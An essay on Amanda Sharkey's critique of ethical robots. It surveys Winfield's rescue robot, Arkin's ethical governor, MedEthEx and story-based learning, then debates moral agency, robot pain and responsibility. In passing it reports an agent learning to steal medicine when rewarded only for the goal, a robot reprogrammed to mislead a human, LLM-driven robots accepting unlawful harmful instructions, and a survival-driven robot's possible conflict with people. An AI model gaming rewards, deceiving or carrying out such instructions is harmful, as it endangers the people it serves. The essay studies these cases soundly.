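# Amanda Sharkey's critique of programming or training robots to be good

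## What Sharkey asked and the machines she examined

Amanda Sharkey is a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who writes on the ethics of robots, especially robots that look after children and older people. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), she asked whether people can trust robots to make good moral decisions. She examined systems that researchers had built and found that each one worked only in a narrow setting. She concluded that the responsible course is to keep robots out of roles that demand moral judgment, rather than continue building "ethical" ones.

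Sharkey surveyed research in machine ethics, which tries to make machines that themselves take moral considerations into account when they act. Robot ethics is about how the people who design and use robots should behave. Her argument depends on distinguishing moral agency from moral competence. A moral agent can act for moral reasons, and others can rightly praise or blame it for what it does. Moral competence is the ability to recognise, judge, act on and explain what is right across varied situations, whether or not anyone could blame the one who has it. Machine ethicists often use "artificial moral agents" to mean machines that make moral decisions without a person's input at the time, though such machines need not be moral agents in the full sense.

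The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sets out the scale that most of the field uses to classify its machines. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, such as the robot camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because of how its makers built it, without representing any moral principle. Moor's example is a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to make decisions in a variety of situations, even when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example of this kind from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots with their three built-in laws. A full ethical agent makes and justifies moral judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality (its thoughts are about things) and free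 will, as a normal adult human does. Moor urged researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents because he thought full ones were too much to hope for and implicit ones were not ambitious enough.

### Simulating the consequences

The case that drew the most attention came from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, connected a small wheeled robot to a simulator of itself and its surroundings, so that a program could try out each possible move before the robot made it. A second robot, standing in for a human, drove straight ahead and could not detect the danger, a virtual "hole" 60 cm square in the floor of a 220 by 180 cm arena.

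The program scores every predicted outcome for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), once for the robot and once for the human. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with four moves:

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and human collide |
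| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

The program then chooses a move using a two-part rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the program picks a move that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it picks the move with the lowest danger to the human. Here the human's danger scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot goes ahead right, although two other moves would have posed no danger to it. In the arena, the two robots usually narrowly missed each other instead of colliding, because the second robot's own obstacle avoidance turned it aside.

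The real runs used about thirty moves because that was as many as the program had time to simulate. The simulator ran at roughly 600 times real speed and the program renewed its predictions every half second, which allowed 300 seconds of simulated time per round, and each move needed 10 seconds of look-ahead.

On its own, the robot steered round the hole every time. With one robot to protect, it intercepted that robot in every run. Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, so that two were heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the first robot saved at least one of them 19 times (about 58%), including 3 times (9%) when it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14. When both were in equal danger, the program favoured neither, and because it recalculated twice a second, the robot could turn from one to the other until it was too late to save either. It succeeded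 when small random differences in starting position or timing put one robot in danger first. A tie-breaking rule would have fixed the problem, but Winfield and colleagues left it out on purpose because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds.

Journalists and engineers saw meaning in the robot's hesitation. Sharkey pointed out that the programming produced both the hesitation and the preferences behind every rescue. One can add that the robot never had to find out that anything was dangerous. Overhead cameras tracked the robots, and a laptop ran a simulation whose model included the hole from the start.

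Sharkey thought such a machine was closer on Moor's scale to the cash machine than to an explicit ethical agent, since it handles one situation and cannot justify what it does. In *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) did not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical in any formal sense. But in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) describes it as, to his knowledge, the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. That description has some merit, because the rule ranks the human's danger above the robot's, and no cash machine contains anything like it. But Moor asked for competence in a variety of situations, and Sharkey is right that the robot lacks it.

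Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little of the design had to do with being good. They set two humanoid robots, each 60 cm tall, to play a version of the shell game, with two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. One robot played the human and did not know which was which. Its assistant did, and had five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. For each option a program predicted where both players would end up and scored the result for each of them as

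q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the player's final distance from the wrong button. A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores above 0.99. One line of code then settles whose score counts. When it was the human's, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. When it was the assistant's own, the assistant went to the right button itself and ignored the human. When Vanderelst and Winfield put a minus sign in front of the human's score, the assistant pointed the human to the wrong button.

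This shows that in these machines the ability to predict people is separate from the disposition to help them, and that the disposition is set by a single line of code, which anyone with access can change. It shows less about competence than it may seem to, since a person who understands others well can also swindle them. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that law and governance should prevent misuse. Winfield, in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, went further and doubted that it was wise to put ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars.

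### Checking an action against rules

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, worked on weapons. He expected military robots to behave better than human soldiers, though not perfectly, because a robot doesn't need to protect itself and has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment. His "ethical governor" sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

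The governor first checks whether the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement prohibit the proposed attack, and blocks it if either does. If neither does, it still blocks the attack unless some rule requires it. If the attack passes both checks, another program searches for the combination of weapon and release point that does the least collateral damage. That program then consults a table of how much damage is acceptable at each of five levels of military necessity.

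Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The program selected a weapon release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

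Sharkey reports several objections from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Many of the rules are unclear. One from Kosovo allowed minimum force against a person about to commit an act that endangers life, if there was no other way to prevent it, and nobody can apply that rule without judging the person's intentions. Commanders can also override the governor when they judge the military need to be great, so Matthias thought "advisor" was a better word for it. The larger difficulty is that Arkin's group assumed the drone's sensors would be able to tell combatants from non-combatants and attach a degree of certainty to the answer. It is hard for a soldier to judge who a person is and what he means to do, but the governor relies on those judgments having already been made.

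### Learning from examples

The next system, MedEthEx, used a rule that nobody wrote. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe the program in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. They built it for one medical dilemma, which is whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

MedEthEx scores each option from −2 to +2 on how far it satisfies or violates three duties: to avoid harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because it conflicts with his long-held religious beliefs. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 on avoiding harm, +2 on doing good and −1 on autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The margins in favour of accepting are therefore −4, −4 and +3. Ethicists hold that the health worker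 should accept, because the decision is fully the patient's own. In another case, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The margins in favour of trying again are +2, +2 and −2, and the ethicists hold that the doctor should try again.

Given four of the eighteen possible such cases, the program searched for logical conditions that fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The resulting rule was that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit. Anderson and colleagues found that this rule also covered the other fourteen cases. The Andersons later put a related system on a humanoid robot to work out when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal. They also asked five ethicists to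 judge the decisions of a successor program. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report in *Machine Ethics* that agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, and that the most contested question was again whether to accept a refusal.

The rule is good, and more interesting than anything in Winfield's robot. But it operates on scores, which in MedEthEx come from the user's answers to a series of questions. The user first has to work out whether this patient's "no" rests on conviction, a false rumour or depression.

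In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, also at Georgia Tech, proposed that a program could learn the values a culture takes for granted by reading its stories instead of relying on ethicists. They tested the idea in Pharmacy World, a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy, where a software agent has to bring home medicine. If the agent is rewarded only for getting the medicine, it learns to steal it, because stealing takes the fewest steps.

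A companion paper, *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), describes the method. A "plot graph" records which events must come before others and which cannot occur in the same story. The graph for Pharmacy World generates 213 stories, which the program arranges as a tree with 827 nodes. The agent earns a reward each time it moves to an event that continues one of the stories. The base reward is 10, weighted by how many of the stories contain the event, and the agent loses 1 for every other state. After 200,000 practice rounds, the agent never stole. It went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drug and walked home. Each examination had a one in four chance of failing. If it failed at the clinic, the agent tried the doctor's office, and if it failed there too, the agent bought a weaker drug that needed no prescription.

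The agent had no concept of theft. It lost a point for stealing only because stealing departed from the plot graph, and any other detour cost it a point too. Harrison and Riedl had drawn the plot graph for this study by hand, so the agent learned good behaviour from their outline of a trip to the pharmacy rather than from a culture's stories. Sharkey granted that the work hinted at how learning from stories might go, but called the actual progress extremely limited, because the study covered one scenario and people chose both the scenario and the rewards.

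### Malle's five components and the verdict of 2017

Sharkey used the psychologist Bertram Malle's five components of moral competence as her yardstick. A moral vocabulary supplies words for norms, breaches of norms and what follows a breach ("fairness", "thief", "forgive"). A system of norms contains what a community expects and forbids. Moral cognition and affect covers recognising that someone has broken a norm, judging how much blame is due and, in humans, the accompanying feelings. Moral decision-making and action is conduct in light of the norms. Moral communication is stating moral judgments and explaining one's decisions to others. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz sort these components into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities.

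Malle thought the norms were too subtle and too dependent on context for anyone to write in by hand. He suggested that a robot learn them from novels, conversations and films, with people correcting its inferences. He had not built such a robot. *Robot Morality* (2017) objects that the components on his list are inconsistent and rely on our ordinary idea of a person, which would bring back the question they were meant to avoid.

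The machines of the time do badly against this list. Winfield's robot had only one norm and no vocabulary, while MedEthEx had three duties but could not act. Sharkey saw "no evidence of an artificial system that has come any way close" to moral competence, and she added that every system was confined to its own domain. The builders would probably have agreed. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had given a robot moral principles, the Andersons' and Winfield's own. Winfield and colleagues later counted five demonstrations, all with "very limited ethics in constrained laboratory settings".

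### The verdict in 2026

Since then, large language models have arrived. These programs learn from enormous amounts of text, and developers then correct them with human feedback, which is close to the upbringing Malle had in mind.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. The raters found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how convincing readers find the advice, which is not quite the same as whether it is right. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) graded models' moral reasoning on a thousand scenarios, using criteria that experts had written. A model's strength in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it reasoned about morals,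 so general ability is a poor basis for inferring moral competence.

Developers have also moved away from lists of prohibitions like Arkin's. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its public description of intended model behaviour around five values, including honesty, care and minimising harm. It reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to train models on why the principles matter. The document describes what OpenAI wants, not how far training achieves it, but no builder of an ethical robot in 2017 could credibly have set such a goal.

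Part of Sharkey's verdict is now out of date. Systems are no longer all confined to one domain, since the same model will discuss a refused antibiotic, a funeral in a war zone and a stolen prescription. Current models also come close to meeting the requirements on Malle's list. They have the vocabulary, can state and apply many norms, and explain their judgments fluently. Moor proposed testing explicit ethical agents by asking for their justifications, and a good language model would pass that test, at least as an adviser. But he added that persuasive justifications establish competence only in the area where the machine has given them.

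That restriction matters because Sharkey was worried about robots in live situations. She set aside medical advisers that receive their information offline, and contrasted them with a robot in a classroom, which has to work out from its own sensors what is going on between people. A written dilemma removes that work, because whoever wrote it has already noticed that something is morally at stake, picked the facts that matter and said who feels what. The user of MedEthEx did the same when filling in the scores.

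The evidence from robotics gives little reason to assume that the skill carries over. Hundt and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave several language models instructions like those a household or workplace robot might receive. The models accepted dangerous and unlawful instructions, including some to take away people's mobility aids. These models are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may refuse. But the test was in writing, so the models failed at judgment and action without having to perceive anything. Winfield wrote in July 2025 that there were still no real-world ethical robots and probably would be none for some years.

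Models that take in video and sound may still close the gap, perhaps quickly, but the tests that models now pass would not show it. Someone would have to put a robot on a ward, tell it nothing about ethics, and see whether it noticed that a patient was refusing her medicine out of fear.

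## Whether a robot could be a moral agent

Even a robot that noticed the frightened patient and responded well might not be a moral agent, because it might not be the kind of thing that anyone could rightly praise. Sharkey's main reason for doubting that robots will become moral agents comes from biology. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral agency needs emotions such as care for others and guilt.
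2. Those emotions depend on a living body.
3. Robots have no living bodies.
4. So robots are not moral agents, and they are unlikely to become so.

Sharkey drew her biological account of morality from Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works on neuroscience. In *Braintrust* (2011), Churchland traced morality back to the way mammals look after themselves. A mammal avoids pain and keeps itself alive, and the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin extend that concern to its close kin. It feels "anxious and awful" when its young are in danger, and pleasure when they are safe. Social life builds on this concern, as mammals learn to predict what others will do, enjoy approval, suffer when the group shuns them, and come to treat the group's standards as their own. In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* (2017), Sharkey added the example of capuchin monkeys that refused to keep working for treats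 when they saw another monkey get a better treat for the same work.

A robot feels no pain or anxiety if someone removes one of its wheels, so it has no concern for itself that could extend to others. Sharkey inferred that only a moral patient, a being whose own suffering matters morally, can develop into a moral agent.

The legal philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *Should we create artificial moral agents?*, reconstructed the argument in nearly the same steps but made it stricter. In his version, moral agency requires emotions directed at other people, such as sympathy, shame and resentment, and those emotions require a living biological make-up, which robots cannot have. If the premises hold, no robot could be a moral agent. Sharkey, by contrast, offered robots' lack of this biology only as a reason for scepticism, and admitted that it was "difficult to rule out" a robot that people had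 trained or raised to be moral.

### Whether moral agency needs emotions

Churchland's account explains how mammals came to care about one another, but it doesn't show that every moral agent must develop the same way. Most children learn to count on their fingers, but a child born without hands can still learn arithmetic. To show that emotions are necessary, Sharkey would need to show, on grounds other than the neuroscience of attachment, that they are part of acting for moral reasons and not only how humans came to do so.

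Capuchins have attachments, suffer from exclusion and seem to resent unfair rewards, but hardly anyone holds them morally responsible. Moral agency must therefore require something besides caring, probably related to reasoning. Still, every moral agent we know of has this biological history, which is a fair reason to doubt that a machine without it will become one.

Sharkey asked how a robot could empathise with distress it had never felt, or reflect on its actions without guilt or regret. The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that morality needs empathy, which he thinks motivates people only weakly and is open to bias. He considers anger and disapproval likelier foundations for moral judgment. Psychopaths lack empathy and reason badly about morals, but they also feel little guilt and are indifferent to punishment, so their case doesn't show that morality needs empathy in particular. Prinz still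 holds that moral judgment, development and motivation all need emotions of some kind. Sharkey noted that he therefore does not refute Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who opposes letting robots decide whom to kill in battle, because Docherty objects that robots lack emotions in general. Prinz does not refute Sharkey's own argument either, because it does not rest on empathy alone.

Malle, whose components of moral competence Sharkey used as her standard, was willing to leave emotions out of a robot. He thought a robot could recognise a broken norm without feeling anything. He also thought it would need empathy less than people do, because human empathy restrains selfishness and a robot would not be selfish.

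The most thorough recent case against the premise comes from the philosopher Jen Semler. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she took the capacities that moral agency seems to require and argued that none of them needs felt experience:

- **Acting.** People act on beliefs and desires that have no particular feel, such as the belief that Switzerland is a country or the desire for a marker to write on a whiteboard.
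- **Having moral concepts.** Someone who had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what they do.
- **Responding to moral reasons.** If an agent believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps for that reason, it has acted for a moral reason.
- **Understanding.** A person who understands why an act is wrong can explain it and apply the explanation to a new case. People understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although nobody knows what it is like to be a hurt octopus.

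The people in these examples are all conscious and lack only one particular experience. The philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She concludes that the burden of proof now lies with those who think consciousness is necessary. This challenges anyone who says an unconscious moral agent is impossible more than it challenges Sharkey, who said only that one was unlikely.

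Motivation is harder to explain. Semler suggests that an unconscious agent could desire that other people do well. The helpful robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game had such a desire in a minimal sense, but adding a minus sign reversed it. A parent's care for a child is much harder to reverse because it is connected to what the parent notices, remembers and fears. But this difference may depend on how much else the concern affects, rather than on whether the agent feels it. If concern for people shaped everything a machine had learned, it would be hard to reverse even if the machine felt nothing.

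Guilt raises a separate problem because it is part of how blame works. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that people in practice praise and blame each other for their behaviour and have no access to the reasons behind it. If so, a robot that reliably followed moral rules would be as responsible as those practices require anyone to be. But Gogoshin also holds that blame changes how people behave because it is painful. A robot wouldn't feel that pain, so its makers would have to find another way for blame to affect what it does next.

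Other philosophers judge moral agency by outward behaviour. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that whether something is a moral agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer takes into account. They thought that an artificial system qualifies at a suitable level. John Sullins built on this in 2006 with three conditions for a robot to be a moral agent. The robot must act without a person's direct control. Its behaviour must be complex enough that observers have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm. And its behaviour must make sense only if observers assume it has a responsibility to someone.

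However, what observers have to assume depends on how much they know. Anyone who knew the two-part rule in Winfield's robot could explain its dithering without mentioning intentions. Semler calls such accounts of moral agency highly revisionary because they include robots by changing the criteria. Sullins also compared robots to guide dogs, as Balogh (2019) describes in *Probing Networked Agency*, arguing that a guide dog deserves praise even though people trained it. The comparison supports Sharkey's position at least as much as Sullins's, because a guide dog is a mammal with the attachments that Churchland described.

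Whether a robot is a moral agent may not matter for some purposes. Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), a blog post on Sharkey's paper, distinguishes good people from good acts. A chess program has no wish to win, but it would be pedantic to deny that it plays chess, and a robot without motives can likewise do good or bad things. This is a sound reply to anyone who argues that a robot can't act well because it lacks feelings. The post also suggests that moral competence may come naturally as machines grow more capable. The MoReBench results count against this, because general ability was a poor predictor of moral reasoning.

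### The robot dog that yelps

Sharkey defended the link between feeling and living bodies at greater length in *Could a robot feel pain?* (2024). She chose pain because anything that feels it must be sentient. Whether robots can feel pain matters for moral agency because she claims that a moral agent must first be a moral patient.

Sharkey began by separating pain from nociception, the reflex response to something harmful. Pain is an experience, and either can occur without the other. Soldiers wounded in battle may at first feel nothing, and people who have lost a limb may feel pain where it used to be. Engineers working on "robot pain" have built only the reflex. One team gave a robot arm an artificial nervous system that produced stronger signals for harder collisions and made the arm pull back accordingly. Another team hit the arm of a small humanoid robot with a black object in view of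 a camera. The robot learned to link the sight of the object with the "pain" signal and afterwards moved out of the object's way.

Biologists face a similar problem with animals, which can't report what they feel, so they look for several kinds of evidence together. An animal is more likely to feel pain if signals from an injury reach brain areas involved in learning and fear, if it guards the wound, and if painkillers reduce these effects. Working to obtain painkillers is also evidence of pain, as is putting up with something harmful only when the reward is large enough.

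Victoria Braithwaite and Lynne Sneddon applied this approach to trout. They injected some fish with bee venom, some with vinegar and some with harmless salt water, and only handled the rest. The fish given venom or vinegar behaved as if in distress and reacted abnormally to changes in their tank. Morphine restored their normal behaviour. James Rose and his colleagues objected that reflexes could explain the results, and that fish lack a neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied that birds also lack a neocortex, yet people accept that birds feel pain.

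Sharkey argues that robots meet few of these criteria and that there would be no point in giving them painkillers. But morphine works by acting on an animal's nervous system, so a robot would fail that test whether or not it felt anything. Designers could also write a "painkiller" command that stopped the robot's distressed behaviour, and the robot would then pass, but this wouldn't show that it had felt pain. The tests are informative about trout because nobody designed trout to pass them. Nussbaum's reply is also a problem for Sharkey. If a bird can feel pain without a neocortex, lacking one familiar structure doesn't by itself rule out pain, and anyone who thinks lacking nerves does would have to explain why.

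When Boston Dynamics released a video of engineers kicking its dog-like robot Spot to show how well it kept its balance, enough viewers protested that CNN reported it. Suppose such a robot also yelped. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher defends a view he calls ethical behaviourism, which holds that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being that has moral status, people should give it the same status. He accepts that sentience may be what ultimately matters, but argues that behaviour has to be sufficient evidence because nobody can observe another being's experience.

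Danaher would not be satisfied by a single yelp from a robot dog. He describes a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg but is jumping up and down the next day, which suggests the friend was pretending. The robot dog would also have to limp, protect its leg and keep away from the person who kicked it. If it did all this as consistently as a real dog, Danaher would say that people should either treat it as they treat a dog or reconsider why they take a dog's yelps seriously.

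Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, replies that how a robot came to behave as it does is also evidence. People infer pain from a yelp because pain is the best explanation of it. The robot dog's yelp has a better explanation: its designers made it yelp when something hits it. It also lacks the kind of nerves and brain that enable real dogs to feel pain. Sharkey agrees and accuses Danaher of avoiding the scientific evidence. That is a little unfair, because Danaher counts the observable workings of the brain as behaviour. But if he counts those, he has no good reason to exclude the circuit that triggers the robot's yelp.

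Danaher replies that parents may one day choose their children's genes, and a designed child would still deserve full moral status. He adds that if you learned that your loving spouse of twenty years was an alien with a silicon-based body, it would be cruel to withdraw your concern. But neither the child nor the alien was designed to imitate feelings, which is what makes the robot dog suspicious. Pain is still the best explanation of the child's crying, and love is still the best explanation of the spouse's affection. People's intuitions about silicon also support Danaher less than he supposes. McLaughlin and Rose found in experiments that people largely reject the idea that a silicon robot would share a living being's conscious states just because it was disposed to behave in the same way.

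Smids's reply is somewhat weaker when nobody programmed the behaviour. The magazine Aeon (2025) described an experiment that applied the trade-off test from animal research to large language models, which showed a preference for avoiding pain. No programmer had to specify that preference. But the models had learned from text written by people who avoid pain, so imitation explains the result at least as well as feeling does.

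### Whether feeling needs a living body

In 2019, Danaher objected mainly to the premise that emotions require biology, which he thought resembled the old belief that a vital force separates living things from everything else. He regarded living creatures as extremely complicated biochemical machines and saw no unbridgeable gap between them and other machines.

Sharkey answers that what matters is how a body is organised, and she does not appeal to a vital force. A living body is "autopoietic", or self-making: it maintains its own organisation, and so does each of its cells. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that conscious experience grows out of this self-maintenance, which appears as hunger, thirst, displeasure and satisfaction. A car or a robot is "allopoietic", because it depends on parts made by other processes. Its parts have no unity to disturb when an engineer adds a sensor or removes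 an arm.

This difference is real, but it makes the premise easier to challenge. If feeling depends on organisation and not on a special substance, someone might build a machine with the right organisation. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed something close to this in 2019. They would give robots vulnerable bodies whose internal condition the robots had to keep within safe limits. They hoped that a robot concerned with its own survival would develop an equivalent of feelings. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues had already suggested that a robot's morality should grow out of values arising from its own body. Both proposals would design robots around the connection Sharkey draws between bodies and caring.

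Nobody knows how fully a machine would have to maintain itself before it could feel anything. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low already regulates its own condition, but few people would say that it feels hungry. Sharkey could insist that feeling requires a body that makes and repairs itself down to its cells, but she would then need to explain why. She assumes the answer when she states that without a nervous system there is "no conscious self". The approach also raises a practical worry. Malle thought robots could manage with little empathy because they would not be selfish. A robot that feared for its own survival would have interests that could conflict with people's, and it would need the restraint that he thought robots could do without.

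Between 2017 and 2024, Sharkey became more confident that robots would not become sentient. In 2017, she wrote that they were unlikely to do so in the near future, and called this "a statement that cannot be proved". In 2024, she found it "difficult to see how consciousness and sentience could ever emerge in such machines". She based this stronger claim on the point about self-making bodies, which she had already used in 2017. She credits the underlying distinction to a 2001 paper by Tom Ziemke and Noel Sharkey, her frequent co-author. Her review of robot pain research did show slow progress, which is evidence that sentient robots are not coming soon, but not that they will never come. Her conclusion to the 2024 paper was closer to what that evidence supports. She saw no grounds for expecting pain in today's robots or in those that engineers will build soon.

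## What calling a robot ethical does to responsibility

If a robot is not a moral agent, people have to answer for what it does. Sharkey worried that they would lose sight of this if researchers went on calling their machines "ethical". She made the argument in pieces, which fit together as follows:

1. Most of what researchers call ethical behaviour in robots is safety behaviour that a programmer fixed beforehand.
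2. The word "ethical" suggests that a robot has human qualities, such as understanding and concern for others, which it lacks.
3. People who accept that suggestion will give the robot decisions it is not competent to make.
4. They will also be slower to admit that they are responsible for the results.

Anyone can check whether the word "ethical" fits the robots by looking at them. Sharkey offered no experiment on whether calling them ethical changes what people do, which is a question for psychology.

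### Safe or ethical

Sharkey compared Winfield's robot, which kept another robot out of a hole, to an autopilot overseeing a smooth landing. Hardly anyone would say the autopilot makes ethical decisions, and she saw little more reason to say it of the robot. In her view, a situation calls for moral competence when the right answer is unclear and depends on understanding the people involved. She therefore proposed plainer names: "safety" for Winfield's work, "patient reminders" for the Andersons', and "military situation advisor" for Arkin's ethical governor.

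"Safety" suits Winfield's robot well. "Patient reminders" describes the job of the Andersons' humanoid but would also fit an alarm clock, because it leaves out that the program weighs a patient's freedom to refuse against the harm of a missed dose. "Advisor" understates the role of Arkin's governor, which can block attacks, even if a commander can overrule it.

The idea that calling a robot "ethical" implies human qualities comes from Noel Sharkey, whose *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) called such words "linguistic Trojan horses". Once readers accept that a robot is "humane", they start to credit it with kindness and mercy, though nothing in the program corresponds to either. His best example is Arkin's plan to give a military robot guilt. The guilt is a single number that rises with each ethical violation people report to the robot, and when it passes a set limit, the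 robot stops firing. Noel Sharkey pointed out that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name for this mechanism, and wouldn't lead anyone to expect it to be aware of its obligations.

He compared this to a thermostat. Suppose the owner of a care home turns down the heating to save money, the residents get hypothermia, and the law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The thermostat protects the residents, but the people who required it made the moral decision. If someone tampered with the setting, nobody would accuse the thermostat of behaving badly. The same is true of the minus sign that made Vanderelst and Winfield's helpful robot point to the wrong button.

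Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2016), in *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, proposed a test for whether a machine's decisions should be called ethical. They held that an ethical decision has to be part of developing ethical expertise, which requires openness to self-doubt. To meet this standard, they argued, a machine must sense some of the outside world, score how acceptable the present situation is, and be able to reprogram itself to do better in future. Winfield's robot had position data and danger scores, but it kept no record of its decisions and could not learn from a failed rescue. Miller and colleagues concluded that suggesting the robot made ethical decisions was misleading.

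That seems right about Winfield's robot, but the test is too broad. Harrison and Riedl's pharmacy agent registered where it was, scored its situation by rewards and changed its behaviour with practice. With a camera and a real pharmacy, it would pass the test while still having no concept of theft. The three conditions don't settle whether the expertise is ethical, which is what matters.

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) directed the complaint at the whole field, arguing that researchers should either show what makes their machines moral and not just safe, or stop calling them moral. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight machine ethicists and commentators. The Andersons replied that ethics is about doing the best action,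 which may involve harm. For example, a robot minding a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car. But this is still a decision about safety, because it weighs a small injury against a large one.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa gave a better example, in which a robot of the distant future feeds a patient who is very ill but of sound mind. When she decides to stop eating and let herself die, the robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. The robot is perfectly safe, but many people would say that it wrongs her, so the word "moral" can describe something that "safe" does not. Fossa still shares Sharkey's concern about language. He would drop the word "agent" because it encourages false expectations, and think of such machines as morally sensitive tools whose morality lies "entirely in our eyes and hands".

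Winfield replied that when you stop a child from walking into a hole in the pavement, you keep her safe but also do something good, because you act out of care for her. He granted that robots have no intentions, but argued that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. By that standard, the guard on a lawnmower blade is ethical too. His reply also attributes the ethics to the designers, as Sharkey wanted.

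Winfield is more persuasive when he defends the work as science. He builds these robots to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, and he remains sceptical about using them in the real world. That is a good reason to do the experiments, but they don't require calling the robots ethical. Meteorologists call a program that simulates a hurricane a model of a hurricane, and Winfield could just as well have called his robots models of ethical choice.

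### Who answers for the machine

Sharkey relies on the account of responsibility that the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson gave in *Computer systems* (2006). Johnson imagined a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. No one else was near it, and neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their decisions had left it there, ready to explode under any sufficient weight. Johnson concluded that a designer, an artefact and a user act together, and that all three can be morally evaluated. She called computer systems "moral entities" because their design makes a moral difference, but denied that they are moral agents.

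*Un-making artificial moral agents* (Johnson and Miller, 2008) makes a similar point by comparing a person who holds a door open for someone carrying a package with a sensor that opens the door. The effect is the same, but the person has done a small good deed, while nobody thinks the sensor deserves praise. Johnson and Miller described computers as "human-tethered" because computers are never completely independent of the people who design them.

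Sharkey used both arguments in her 2017 commentary on the principle that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", issued by the EPSRC, a British research council. She agreed with the principle but objected that it came without reasons or guidance about where people should use robots. She was also dissatisfied with its advice that robots should comply with existing law as far as practicable, because legislators had not had robots in mind. Britain's Human Rights Act, for example, does not explicitly protect an older person from being left almost entirely to a robot's care.

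The disagreement about responsibility is smaller than the dispute over the word "ethical" suggests. The Andersons say that their machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, and so are not full ethical agents. They see this as a good thing because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its unethical behaviour. A researcher can therefore call a machine ethical and still be clear about who is responsible for it.

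The landmine example strongly supports the claim that people remain responsible for a machine after they have walked away from it. It gives much weaker support to the claim that no machine could ever be responsible, because nobody was tempted to blame the landmine. The door example has the same problem. The door cannot detect that anyone is carrying a package, and that alone could explain why nobody thanks it.

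Dependence on others does not normally cancel responsibility either. Children owe their characters largely to parents and teachers, and they grow up to be responsible adults. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, starts from the fact that people generally hold companies responsible although companies are not human. Companies depend on people as much as any robot does. When a company is at fault, its directors may be too, so blaming a machine would not have to mean excusing its maker.

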